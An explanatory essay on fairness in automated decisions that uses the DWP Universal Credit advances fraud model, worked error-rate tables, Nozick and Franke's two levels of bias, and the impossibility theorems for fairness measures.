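# First- and second-level bias in automated decisions: the value judgements in choosing a fairness measure

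## How an automated decision is tested for fairness

An automated decision system is a computer program that makes decisions about people or prepares them for an official to make. Banks use such systems to grant loans, courts to set bail, and benefit agencies to pick claims to check. First-level bias occurs when the system applies a standard unevenly, so that the same rule is harder on some people than on others. Second-level bias occurs when the people who chose the standard did so in a biased way. A standard is any rule, target or weighting used to judge cases, including the measure an auditor uses to decide whether a system is fair. The usual fairness tests check for first-level bias by counting what the system does to people in different groups and comparing the counts.

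### From data to decision

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system that illustrates the parts. DWP pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on a low income or out of work, and new claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance on it. In 2024–25 the department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion. It used to require every claimant to attend an appointment in person before it paid an advance. Now a machine learning model assesses the requests for risk of fraud. DWP has published a fairness assessment of the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), and a technical record, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

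The Universal Credit service passes the details of each claim to the model in real time, and the model uses this data to predict a target, which here is fraud. Nobody at DWP knows at the moment of payment whether a request is fraudulent. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) explains that prediction is needed because the decision depends on a fact that is still unknown when the decision has to be made. DWP trained the model on the recorded outcomes of past requests, so the model predicts an entry in the records, and it predicts fraud only as far as the records are right. The fairness assessment has the same limit, since it counts a flag as correct if a member of staff went on to refuse the payment.

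The model uses the data to calculate a score, the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the score is above a threshold, the system flags the claimant for staff to review, as Counsel magazine describes. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, write this step as Ŷ = 1 if R > t, where R is the score, t the threshold and Ŷ the yes-or-no result.

Finally, a DWP employee reviews the available information and approves or refuses the advance. The department does not tell this employee the score, or even that the model made the referral. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that the question of fairness arises at this stage, in the rule for using a prediction, and that the prediction by itself creates no unfairness. A score of 0.7 might lead one agency to stop a payment and another to ask for one more document, and the second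 agency would have much less to justify. In November 2026 DWP was also testing a model to select Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

### Why people compare results across groups

A single wrong flag is poor evidence of unfairness. Any system that predicts imperfectly will flag some honest people, and a claimant whose advance is held up cannot tell from her own case whether she was unlucky or the system makes this mistake more often with people like her. To find out, someone has to compare how often the system wrongly flags people in different groups, using many cases. This comparison rests on the principle of treating like cases alike, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* uses to organise much of the debate.

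Hardt and colleagues reject hiding group membership from the model as a way to avoid the counting, because other items in the data can reveal the group, as a postcode may reveal ethnicity. They call these items redundant encodings. Outsiders often cannot inspect a model's workings. DWP, for example, withholds its model's architecture and data sets under freedom of information law. The measures that Hardt and colleagues propose suit such cases because they need only each person's group, the system's result and the true outcome.

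Checking a model's results can reveal disparities that a list of its inputs would not. In 2024–25 the model referred requests from non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals, according to DWP. That ratio does not establish bias (DWP treats such gaps as a signal to look further), but a claimant would want someone to have checked it. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, took up concerns about possible discrimination by nationality in these claims and sought assurance from DWP. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that it closed the matter with no further action.

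Testers must choose which groups to compare, because counting cannot settle that question. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* opens with this problem and the prior one of why differences between groups should concern us at all. In Britain, the choice depends partly on the Equality Act 2010, which protects nine characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex. Unfortunately, it also depends on what data the agency holds. DWP could test only one of the nine characteristics, age, because too few of the claimants flagged by the model had answered its optional equality questions.

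### One group, worked through

Suppose an agency runs its system on 1,000 benefit claimants, called group A, and later learns which of them overclaimed, meaning that they received more than the rules allow. In total, 500 had overclaimed. The system flagged 500 people, 400 of them correctly.

| Group A | Overclaimed | Did not overclaim | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 400 | 500 |
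| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group that actually overclaimed, here 500/1,000 = 50%. The share flagged is also 50%. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who did not overclaim, 100/500 = 20%. The false negative rate is the share missed among people who did overclaim, also 100/500 = 20%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who had overclaimed, 400/500 = 80%.

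The false positive rate is the share of honest claimants who are flagged, which is different from the share of flags that are wrong. Here the 100 wrong flags make both figures 20%, but only because there are 500 honest claimants and 500 flags. If there were another 500 honest claimants, none of them flagged, the false positive rate would fall to 10%, while the share of flags that are wrong would stay at 20%. The two measures are often confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, defines the false positive rate as a share of the people flagged.

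A claimant who has not overclaimed has a one in five chance of being wrongly flagged, which is the false positive rate. How a flag affects her depends on what the agency does next. DWP paid the median advance on the day of the request if no fraud control had picked it out, and one day later if the model had flagged it and staff then approved it. A day's delay may matter a good deal to someone who asked for the money to pay a bill. Once she is flagged, the positive predictive value also matters to her. Four in five flagged claimants have overclaimed, and a reviewer who knows this may read her papers with suspicion. DWP tries to prevent that by mixing requests from a control group in with the flagged ones.

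A claimant who has overclaimed has an 80% chance of being flagged. If the system flags him, he cannot complain that it was wrong about him, but he may object that it missed 100 others who also overclaimed, particularly if most of them belong to another group. The flag may even help him because, according to DWP's technical record, a check before payment prevents an overpayment that the department would later recover from him as a debt.

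For the agency, the positive predictive value measures how productively staff spend their time on reviews. Here, 500 reviews find 400 overclaims, whereas 500 random reviews would find about 250, so the system does 1.6 times as well as chance. (DWP similarly compares its own model with a random sample and reports a figure of 2.9 times.) The false negative rate reflects the money lost to overclaims that the system misses. It is also the hardest of these figures to measure, because an agency has little reason to investigate people it has not flagged, which leaves the bottom row of the table blank. DWP fills in some of that row by sending staff a random sample of the requests that the model rated low-risk.

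All these figures except the base rate change with the threshold. Suppose the agency raises it, so that the system flags only 300 people, 280 of them correctly. The false positive rate drops from 20% to 4% and the positive predictive value rises to 93%, but the system now misses 220 of the 500 overclaimers, a false negative rate of 44%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to hold up an honest claimant compared with missing a dishonest one. That comparison is a value judgement, a judgement about what is good, owed or important, and more data on the same claimants would not settle it.

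In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer also asked DWP how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation, what proportion of those referrals staff had upheld (in effect, the positive predictive value), and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and it included none of the figures. Presumably the department does not count the advances model, which refers requests to staff for a decision on payment.

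### From a count to a fairness measure

A fairness measure compares the same figure across groups, usually with the requirement that it be equal for all of them. There are many such measures, and they differ in which figure has to match.

Demographic parity means that the same share of each group receives the decision. The system flags 50% of group A, so it would have to flag 50% of any other group, whatever that group's base rate. The measure does not depend on whether the flags are correct, so a system could meet it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in another.

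Equalized odds means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. Another group would have to match group A's 20% on both, though the share of people flagged could differ. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed the measure, point out that a system which never errs always satisfies it. They also offer a weaker version, equal opportunity, which applies only to people who deserve the good outcome. In a benefit check, those are the people who have not overclaimed, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates.

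Calibration within groups applies to scores, before anyone sets a threshold. It requires that, in every group, people given a risk score of x have the property at rate x. For example, seven in ten claimants scored 0.7 have overclaimed in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without calibration, an official would have reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

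If a flag is treated as a score of 0.8 and no flag as a score of 0.2, the scores are calibrated for group A, because 80% of flagged people and 20% of unflagged people have overclaimed. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), calibration with only two score levels amounts to equal predictive values, which means that flags are correct equally often across groups, and so are decisions not to flag. A calibrated score can still be useless. If all 1,000 people in group A receive a score of 0.5, the score is perfectly calibrated, since half of them have overclaimed, but it doesn't help identify which half.

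*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposes individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly and makes no reference to groups. Someone must first supply a distance d(x, y) that expresses how much any two people differ for the task at hand. The system's treatment of the two may then differ by no more than that distance, so if two claimants are 0.1 apart, their chances of being flagged may differ by at most ten percentage points. A sharp threshold breaks this rule for very similar people on either side of it, so the scheme lets the system decide partly at random. Dwork and colleagues imagine a regulator imposing the distance or a civil rights organisation proposing it, and they want it to be public and open to revision.

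An agency cannot adopt all of these measures, because some of them conflict except in special cases, as Kleinberg and colleagues proved for calibration and a form of equal error rates. It therefore matters who chooses the measure and on what grounds. For its advances model, DWP chose the share of each group flagged and the positive predictive value in each group. It takes it as a good sign when a group that the model flags more often also has a higher share of correct flags. It does not insist on demographic parity because, it reasons, fraud risk varies across types of claim. Neither of its figures is the false positive rate, which an honest claimant would probably ask about first. DWP did at least write its choice down, whereas people often make the choices and assumptions behind such systems implicitly, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) observe in *Prediction-Based Decisions and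 Fairness*.

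## Conceptual analysis: bias in applying a standard and bias in choosing it

An auditor can use a table of flags and outcomes to check whether DWP's model flags claimants correctly at the same rate in every age group. The table is little help in deciding whether DWP had good reasons to judge its model by that rate. The American philosopher Robert Nozick separated these two questions in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), and the Swedish researcher Ulrik Franke applied the distinction to automated decisions in 2022.

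### Nozick's definitions

According to the University of Vermont's *Summary of Chapter 3 of Robert Nozick's The Nature of Rationality*, Nozick held that a rational person considers the reasons for and against a belief and also tries to correct for bias in how she got those reasons.

Franke explains the two levels of bias with the example of a banker. Suppose the banker grants loans to members of group X on the spot but asks members of group Y for their latest payslip. This is first-level bias, which Nozick defines as the uneven application of existing standards. Now suppose the banker asks every applicant for a payslip because he has worked out that this will exclude group Y. This is second-level bias, since he applies the standard evenly but chose it for a biased reason.

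For Nozick, second-level bias requires that some of the people who put a standard forward were motivated at least partly by the belief that it would exclude or harm particular groups. The definition covers weights too, so a banker who kept all his old criteria but made payslips count double, because he believed this would exclude or harm a particular group, would be biased at the second level.

Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and all 200 would repay. In group X, 90 people can produce a payslip, but in group Y only 40 can, because more of them are self-employed or paid in cash. The banker lends to everyone with a payslip and to nobody else. An auditor who checks whether he followed his rule will find no exceptions, but one who compares approval rates will find 90% against 40% and want an explanation. The rates would be the same if the banker had inherited the rule and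 never thought about group Y, so comparing outcomes can't show what motivated the choice of a standard.

Nozick also describes second-level discrimination as deliberately biased sampling. The standards in use are not a random sample of those that might be relevant to a decision. The criteria that people offer to justify those standards are not a random sample either, nor an "objectively justified subset" of the criteria that might be relevant. The banker could defend payslips by saying that they are quick to check and hard to forge, which may well be true, without mentioning that bank statements might predict repayment equally well.

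The random sample is a benchmark because someone who chose standards at random could not be targeting anyone. No bank would choose its lending rules that way, so in practice whether a choice counts as biased depends almost entirely on whether it was objectively justified. The definition leaves open what would count as an objective justification, and any test for it would be another standard that someone had to choose.

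A standard can also stay in use after the motive for choosing it is gone. If the banker retires and his successor keeps the payslip rule because it predicts repayment well, is the rule still biased? Nozick concedes that such cases are more complicated to define and judge, and Franke leaves them unresolved.

### Franke's four kinds of bias

The University of Vermont's summary illustrates second-level bias with a firm where nobody discriminates against a certain group, but whose policies ensure that no member of the group will qualify. Someone may have written the policies to keep the group out, or nobody may have thought about it. Nozick allowed for the unintended case in a note, where he called it second-level arbitrariness. Franke extended the idea to the first level, which gave him four kinds of bias. He defines discrimination as bias that is intentional and meant to exclude certain cases,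 and arbitrariness as all other bias.

| | Discrimination | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|
| First level (applying a standard) | A banker asks only group Y for a payslip | A device for measuring blood oxygen gives readings that are too high more often for Black patients |
| Second level (choosing a standard) | A banker asks everyone for a payslip in order to exclude group Y | A school board fills online classes in alphabetical order, and the last classes wait longest for a teacher |

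The school example comes from Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*. In 2020–21, school boards in the Toronto area sorted children into online classes by surname. The boards were slow to hire teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. Most of the children whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. In US census data, 6.8% of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. Stinson once supervised an exam in which nearly all of the 80 or so students in the last alphabetical group were Asian. Their hall had the same desks and lighting as the others, so the sorting did them no harm. Alphabetical order becomes a biased standard only when someone uses it to allocate something scarce that people need.

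Arbitrariness comes in degrees. Franke imagines someone who has read only the chapter on Kant in an ethics textbook and applies Kant's principles evenly to everything. This person's choice of Kant is arbitrary. Reading the other chapters would make it less arbitrary, though never perfectly unbiased. Franke also counts pardons as arbitrariness, because a pardon is a deliberate exception to a rule, but one meant to benefit one person rather than to exclude anyone. If a banker waived the payslip requirement for his friends, and all his friends belonged to group X, I suspect this distinction would reassure few members of group Y.

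Discrimination in Franke's sense can be legitimate. A lender that chooses its standards to exclude people who cannot repay discriminates at the second level, and Franke thinks any prudent lender must do so, mainly for the sake of its other customers. He adds that even the person it refuses might come to agree that the refusal was for the best. His usage also differs from the legal one, since most jurisdictions recognise unintended discrimination.

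The ordinary credit check differs from the payslip rule because inability to repay is relevant to whether someone should get a loan, and membership of group Y is not. Franke's table does not record that difference, and drawing it requires a view about what lending is for. Moral theories also differ on how much the lender's intention matters. An act utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, would ignore it, while many deontologists, who judge acts by duties, would consider it very important.

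### The pulse oximeter

The device in the table is a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light into a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues reported that oximeters overestimated blood oxygen more often in Black patients than in white patients. Franke classes this as first-level arbitrariness. Hospitals use the same device and mean to apply the same standard, the percentage of oxygen in the blood, to every patient, but the device's errors make them apply it unevenly.

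Franke calls the error arbitrary, even though it always runs in the same direction, because the designers did not intend it. They probably tested their oximeters mostly on people like themselves, and a team with different skin colours might just as unintentionally have built one that was inaccurate for other patients.

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026) tested five oximeter models that NHS England used to monitor Covid patients at home. When a typical darker-skinned patient and a typical lighter-skinned patient had the same true oxygen level, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average for the darker-skinned patient. A difference this small matters near a threshold. Suppose a clinic calls in anyone with a reading of 92% or less, and two patients both have a true level of 92%. If the oximeter shows 92% for the lighter-skinned patient and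 93% for the darker-skinned one, only the lighter-skinned patient gets a call. The researchers found that such differences can produce substantially more false negatives for darker-skinned patients. They also produce fewer false positives, but that does little for a patient whose low oxygen goes unnoticed.

However, the case is partly second-level. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, connect the error with light sources that emit a mixture of wavelengths, and argue that single-wavelength sources could minimise it. The engineers therefore had a choice of light source. Manufacturers also choose whom to test their devices on. The trade magazine Sleep Review reported on a study of the summaries that the US regulator issues when it clears an oximeter for sale. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 search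 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the regulator issued guidance on the subject. Other manufacturers may have tested a mixed group without the summary mentioning it.

In January 2025 the regulator, the FDA, proposed larger trials with participants across a range of skin tones, which researchers would assess both by eye against a colour scale and by calculation. This would change the standard itself. An oximeter may have fully met the earlier, weaker rules, in which case the rules were at fault. The uneven readings are first-level arbitrariness, caused partly by second-level arbitrariness in how people decided what counted as a good enough test. A claim of innocence also becomes less convincing over time, as Franke acknowledges. A manufacturer that still tests mainly on light-skinned people can foresee the result, though whether a foreseen but unwanted effect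 counts as intended is a separate problem.

### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

Nozick's own example of how second-level bias could escape notice is the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973 it considered 12,763 applicants for graduate study and admitted 44% of the men but only 35% of the women, a gap too large to put down to chance. Each department made its own decisions, so the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues went through the figures department by department in 1975. These are the six largest:

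| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| Total | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Four of the six departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, and the other two admitted women at a slightly lower rate. Women's overall admission rate was lower because of where they applied. Departments A and B admitted nearly two thirds of their applicants, and just over half of the men applied to one of them, compared with 7% of the women. University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* recalculates the totals as if men and women had applied to each department in equal numbers, and finds that the departments would have admitted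 39% of the men and 43% of the women. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Bickel and his colleagues concluded that the admissions committees were fair on the whole. They attributed the gap to upbringing and education, which had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Their finding about the committees assumes that the men and women applying to each department were equally qualified, because the figures do not include qualifications. If only exceptionally able women dared to apply to an engineering department, and it admitted them at the same rate as the men, the department was holding women to a higher standard.

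Nozick accepted that the committees were fair and asked why the university did not give each department places in proportion to its number of well-qualified applicants. Suppose the university underfunded some departments because many of their students were women, or because administrators thought less of the subjects that women studied. Every committee could then apply its standards evenly, and women would still face worse odds. Nozick said he was not claiming that this had happened, only that the Berkeley statistics did not rule it out.

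Two universities could both have exactly the admissions table above but size their departments differently. One sets the size of each department by the cost of its laboratories and the number of jobs in the field. At the other, a finance committee has kept the departments that attract women small. Any test that uses only the admissions data must give the same result for both. To tell them apart, an investigator would need budget papers, minutes or interviews, or perhaps figures showing whether a department's funding fell after its share of women rose. Some of this evidence would be statistical, as Franke points out, but it would be about the university's choices rather than its applicants.

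Passing a first-level test is no evidence that the standard for an automated decision was well chosen. For example, software developers can use the fairness toolkits from Amazon, IBM, Google and Microsoft to check whether a system satisfies a given fairness measure, but not whether it was the right measure to use.

### Why second-level arbitrariness is probably common

Franke gives eight reasons to expect second-level arbitrariness in automated decisions, and half of them concern data. Developers try out their methods on existing data because it is convenient, even if it may not be the data they need. Image recognition, for example, took off using ImageNet, a large collection of pictures from the internet that was used because it was available, not because anyone had shown it to be a fair sample of the world. Developers also prefer large data sets, since algorithms usually improve with more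 data. In countries where many people have no birth certificate or proof of identity, the data that would best serve the poor may not exist. Devices that collect detailed data, such as smartphones, are also unevenly distributed.

Stinson gives an example of this last problem. A phone app called Street Bump detected jolts during car journeys and reported them to a central system for allocating road repairs. The aim was to allocate repairs more fairly, but people in wealthy neighbourhoods were much more likely to own smartphones, so the app was better at finding potholes there.

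Three more of Franke's reasons concern how organisations work. Teams usually reuse components from earlier projects. In many cases nobody learns whether a decision was right (a person refused a loan never gets the chance to repay it), so bad results do not force anyone to reconsider the standard. Finally, the buyer is often not the user. Nobody would buy a soap dispenser for their own bathroom if it failed to detect their hand, but the person who orders one for a public toilet may never find out that it fails for some users.

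The remaining reason is that people who build these systems rarely hear about second-level bias, because researchers write about it much less than about first-level bias. I find this less convincing, since researchers have also discussed the problem under other names. *The Ethical Gravity Thesis* (Kasirzadeh and Klein, 2021) cites earlier work by Passi and Barocas on "problem formulation", in which people turn a policy aim into something a computer can predict through a series of steps, each of them a choice of standard.

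A reviewer of Franke's article objected that most of these are habits rather than standards. Few developers would defend the principle that existing data sets are best. Franke replied with Nozick's example of the Greeks, who knew that the plays of Aeschylus and Sophocles were worth their attention before Aristotle explained why in the *Poetics*. People can therefore have a standard before anyone has stated it.

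That is true, but the Greeks were judging the plays, while a team that reuses last year's data because it is already on the server may not be judging anything. One way to find out would be to offer the team a smaller but better balanced data set. If they turned it down because of its size, size was one of their standards, even if they had never written it down. Whether the team was judging probably makes little difference to the people whose cases the system decides, because the data shapes the system's rule either way.

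Franke explains how people could settle on a standard without considering the alternatives. Finding out how often this happens would require records and interviews, because analysing the definitions cannot establish frequency. Franke says only that second-level arbitrariness is "probably" quite common and that second-level discrimination would be much harder to prove. A thoughtless choice also need not be a bad one, since a team that reuses a well-tested component out of habit may end up with the one it would have chosen after a careful comparison.

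### Where the line between the levels falls

First-level bias is roughly bias in the data and the model, and second-level bias is roughly bias in the policy. The division is only rough because somebody chooses the data, and that choice can be second-level bias even though its result shows up as first-level bias in the output. In 2020 an image tool that sharpens blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training data, which consisted mainly of pictures of white people, and said that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. If he was right, the choice of pictures determined whom the tool would misrepresent.

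In other cases, nothing is wrong with the data. Stinson notes that fixing the data in the Toronto schools would have meant giving the children new surnames. The school boards' records were accurate, and the problem was what the boards used them for.

A system for allocating extra health care in the United States shows how hard it can be to assign a case to one level. Franke lists it as an example of first-level arbitrariness, but Kasirzadeh and Klein trace the problem to a decision to predict patients' costs instead of how much care they needed. Black patients received less care than white patients with the same needs, so their costs were lower and the system underestimated how ill they were.

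Both descriptions are reasonable. If the standard was medical need, the system applied it unevenly, which is first-level bias. If the standard was predicted cost, the system could have applied it evenly, and the mistake was choosing that standard. The level of bias therefore depends on which standard we take as given, and an organisation has some freedom to pick the description that suits it. If it declares that its standard is whatever its system measures, it can recast an embarrassing test result as a policy question that the test does not cover.

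### Other ways to classify bias

Kasirzadeh and Klein sort ethical problems by four levels, which they adapt from the vision scientist David Marr. The top level is the overall goal, such as lending to whoever will bring the most profit. The next three, in descending order, are the mathematical problem that stands in for the goal, the algorithm that solves it, and the details of the program and its data. Their "ethical gravity thesis" is that an ethical problem at one level will persist at every level below. Work at a lower level can add new ethical problems but cannot reliably remove those from higher levels.

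Their example is a payday lender that wants customers who will never clear their debts but will not go bankrupt. A conscientious programmer could hide protected characteristics from the model, satisfy a fairness measure and document everything, and the system would still trap people in debt.

Kasirzadeh and Klein argue for the thesis in two steps. If the program does what the goal requires, it will have the goal's harmful effects. If it does not, perhaps because the programmer has quietly made it gentler, code reviews and tests will tend to expose the difference as a bug, and the employer will want it fixed. They present this as a reasonable expectation that allows for exceptions. The argument is persuasive for the payday lender, whose business depends on the harm. The second step is weaker in the health care case. The underestimates there harmed patients and also raised costs, since untreated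 illness tends to get worse, so the organisation had its own reasons to want a better target.

This classification divides choices differently from Nozick's. Kasirzadeh and Klein put data sets at the bottom, whereas on Nozick's distinction the choice of a data set can belong to the second level, along with the choice of a goal. People make choices at all four of Kasirzadeh and Klein's levels, so second-level bias can enter at any of them. Kasirzadeh and Klein require only bad effects, not bad intentions, which brings them closer to Franke's arbitrariness than to Nozick's original definition. They add a reason to expect that correcting uneven application will not fix a bad standard. They allow for influence in the other direction too: as with Franke's lamppost, a team that can afford only free public data may have to change what it sets out to do.

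Stinson wants to separate the question of where bias occurs from the question of who is to blame for it. In 1996, Friedman and Nissenbaum divided bias into three types: preexisting bias, which comes from society or the designers; technical bias, which comes from the limits of the technology; and emergent bias, which appears when people use the system. Street Bump seems to fit all three. Stinson prefers to look for bias at each stage of building and using a system, from selecting the problem and collecting data to designing the algorithm, building the model and using it.

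Franke's table is rather coarse on responsibility. His arbitrariness column includes both designers who could not have known about a risk and designers who never bothered to ask. Stinson borrows a finer distinction from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who calls people reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk and negligent if they are unaware of a risk they should have known about. Stinson thinks the Toronto school boards may fall into a grey area, because it is hard to say whether they should have foreseen the problem.

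In *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2024) follow the philosopher Thomas Kelly in defining bias as the violation of a symmetry standard relevant in the context. They reject the broader definition of bias as any deviation from a standard, because it would make every crime a bias. They distinguish three kinds of bias: errors in representing the world, unequal treatment of groups, and departures from an ideal way of reasoning. The oximeter is biased in the first two ways, since its readings are wrong and are too high more often for one group than for another.

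On this view, bias is not always bad. For example, a financial questionnaire should treat US citizens and foreigners differently in questions about residence permits. Waters and Honenberger therefore recommend that anyone who calls a system biased state which symmetry it violates and why that matters. This would have helped with the health care system, where the answer depends on whether one considers need or cost.

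Second-level bias does not fit easily into their scheme, though. Their three types describe how a system represents, treats or reasons about things, while second-level bias lies with the people who set the system up. The banker who asks everyone for a payslip treats all his applicants alike. His bias appears only when one compares the rule he chose with the rules he did not choose, and his loan records will not contain those alternatives.

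## What the impossibility proofs force and what they leave open

Two proofs from 2016 and 2017 limit which fairness measures an agency can satisfy together. Both came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending, and both apply only when the groups' base rates differ. One concerns yes-or-no decisions and the other scores.

### Yes-or-no decisions

In group A, 500 of the 1,000 claimants had overclaimed. Group B also has 1,000 claimants, but only 200 of them overclaimed. If the system has a false negative rate of 20% in both groups, and 80% of its flags are correct in both, it catches 160 of the 200 overclaimers in group B and flags 200 people in total, 40 of them wrongly. Group B has 800 honest claimants, so its false positive rate is 40/800 = 5%, compared with 20% in group A.

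An honest member of group A is therefore four times as likely to be reviewed as an honest member of group B. To remove that gap by setting both error rates at 20% in each group, the agency has to flag 160 honest people in group B. It still catches 160 overclaimers there, so only half of its flags in that group are now correct.

| | Group A | Group B, equal predictive value | Group B, equal error rates |
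|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overclaimed, flagged | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| Overclaimed, not flagged | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Honest, flagged | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| Honest, not flagged | 400 | 760 | 640 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 50% |

The change puts 120 more honest members of group B under review without helping honest members of group A. The agency would presumably prefer to lower group A's false positive rate to 5%, but it would then have to cut its wrong flags in group A from 100 to 25 while still catching 400 overclaimers. That would require a better model, and the cut would raise group A's predictive value to 94%, so the two groups' predictive values would differ again.

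Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that explains why the agency keeps running into this. It follows from the definitions. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them have overclaimed. The system misses a share of these equal to the false negative rate (FNR), so it makes (1 − FNR) × pN correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. At 80%, that is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the number of honest people, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

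FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, only the first factor can differ, and it depends only on the base rate. The size of the conflict therefore depends on how far apart the base rates are. If 22% of group A had overclaimed instead of 50%, its false positive rate would be 5.6%, and hardly anyone would complain about the difference from 5%.

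All three measures can match if the base rates are equal or if the system never makes a mistake. They can also match if the system misses some overclaimers but never flags an honest person. Its predictive value is then 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, so it could catch 80% of overclaimers in each group (400 of 500 in group A and 160 of 200 in group B) and match on all three. The measures can also match if every flag is wrong. A system that predicts human behaviour will rarely come close to having no wrong flags or only wrong ones.

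### Scores

Kleinberg and colleagues separately proved that risk scores can meet three conditions at once only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The first condition is calibration within groups. The second is that people without the property have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people with the property do too. The last two, which together can be called balance, extend equalized odds to scores, since they rule out giving honest members of one group higher scores on average than honest members of the other.

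The two groups of claimants are enough to show how the proof works. If ten people have a score of 0.7 and the scores are calibrated, seven of them have overclaimed, and their scores also add up to seven. The same holds at every score, so the scores of a whole group must add up to the number of overclaimers in it, which is 500 for group A and 200 for group B. Let x be the average score of honest claimants and y the average score of overclaimers. Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups, which gives two equations:

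Group A: 500x + 500y = 500

Group B: 800x + 200y = 200

Dividing the first by 500 and the second by 200 gives x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1. Subtracting one from the other gives 3x = 0, so x is 0 and y is 1. Every honest claimant must therefore have a score of 0 and every overclaimer a score of 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions, such as giving everyone the base rate as a score.

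The theorem holds however the scores are produced, even if the system uses group membership or assigns scores partly at random. It applies equally to an experienced caseworker who estimates each claimant's risk by judgement, so an agency cannot avoid it by replacing software with people. Requiring only approximate equality helps little, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Demographic parity for scores, meaning the same average score in each group, conflicts with calibration even more directly, because calibrated scores average to each group's base rate, which is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B.

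The two theorems are easy to confuse, but calibrated scores do not guarantee equal predictive values once an agency applies a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and everyone above it scores 0.9 in group A and 0.7 in group B. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, 90% of the flags are correct in group A and 70% in group B. An agency therefore has to check its decisions even if it has already checked its scores for calibration.

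### Which measure gives way

Chouldechova describes three ways to proceed when the base rates differ. The agency can let the false positive rates differ (the middle column of the table), let the predictive values differ (the last column), or let the false negative rates differ. Under the third option, to keep both groups at a predictive value of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, the agency would have to flag only 125 people in group A, 100 of them correctly, and miss 400 of that group's 500 overclaimers. When Chouldechova tried this option on the COMPAS data, the false negative rate for Black defendants had to rise to about 70%.

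She suggests that letting the predictive values differ may be the best option in some cases, for example by using a different threshold for each group. In her data, where the base rates were 51% and 39%, a small difference in predictive value allowed a wide range of error rates. The same difference would help less if the base rates were 50% and 20%. Another compromise is to keep the scores calibrated and equalize only one of the error rates. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that this is possible, but that the result is no better than randomizing some of an existing system's predictions. An agency would have trouble explaining to a claimant that it had deliberately made its system less accurate to be fair to her.

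Who is harmed depends on the option. Suppose a flag holds up a payment for ten days. With equal predictive values, honest members of group A wait two days on average and honest members of group B wait half a day. Chouldechova proved in general that, for a simple two-level penalty, the difference in the average penalty for honest people equals the size of the penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With equal error rates, honest people in both groups wait two days on average, but a reviewer who opens a file from group B is as likely to be looking at an honest person as at an overclaimer. If the false negative rates differ instead, honest people fare equally well in both groups, but the agency loses much more money.

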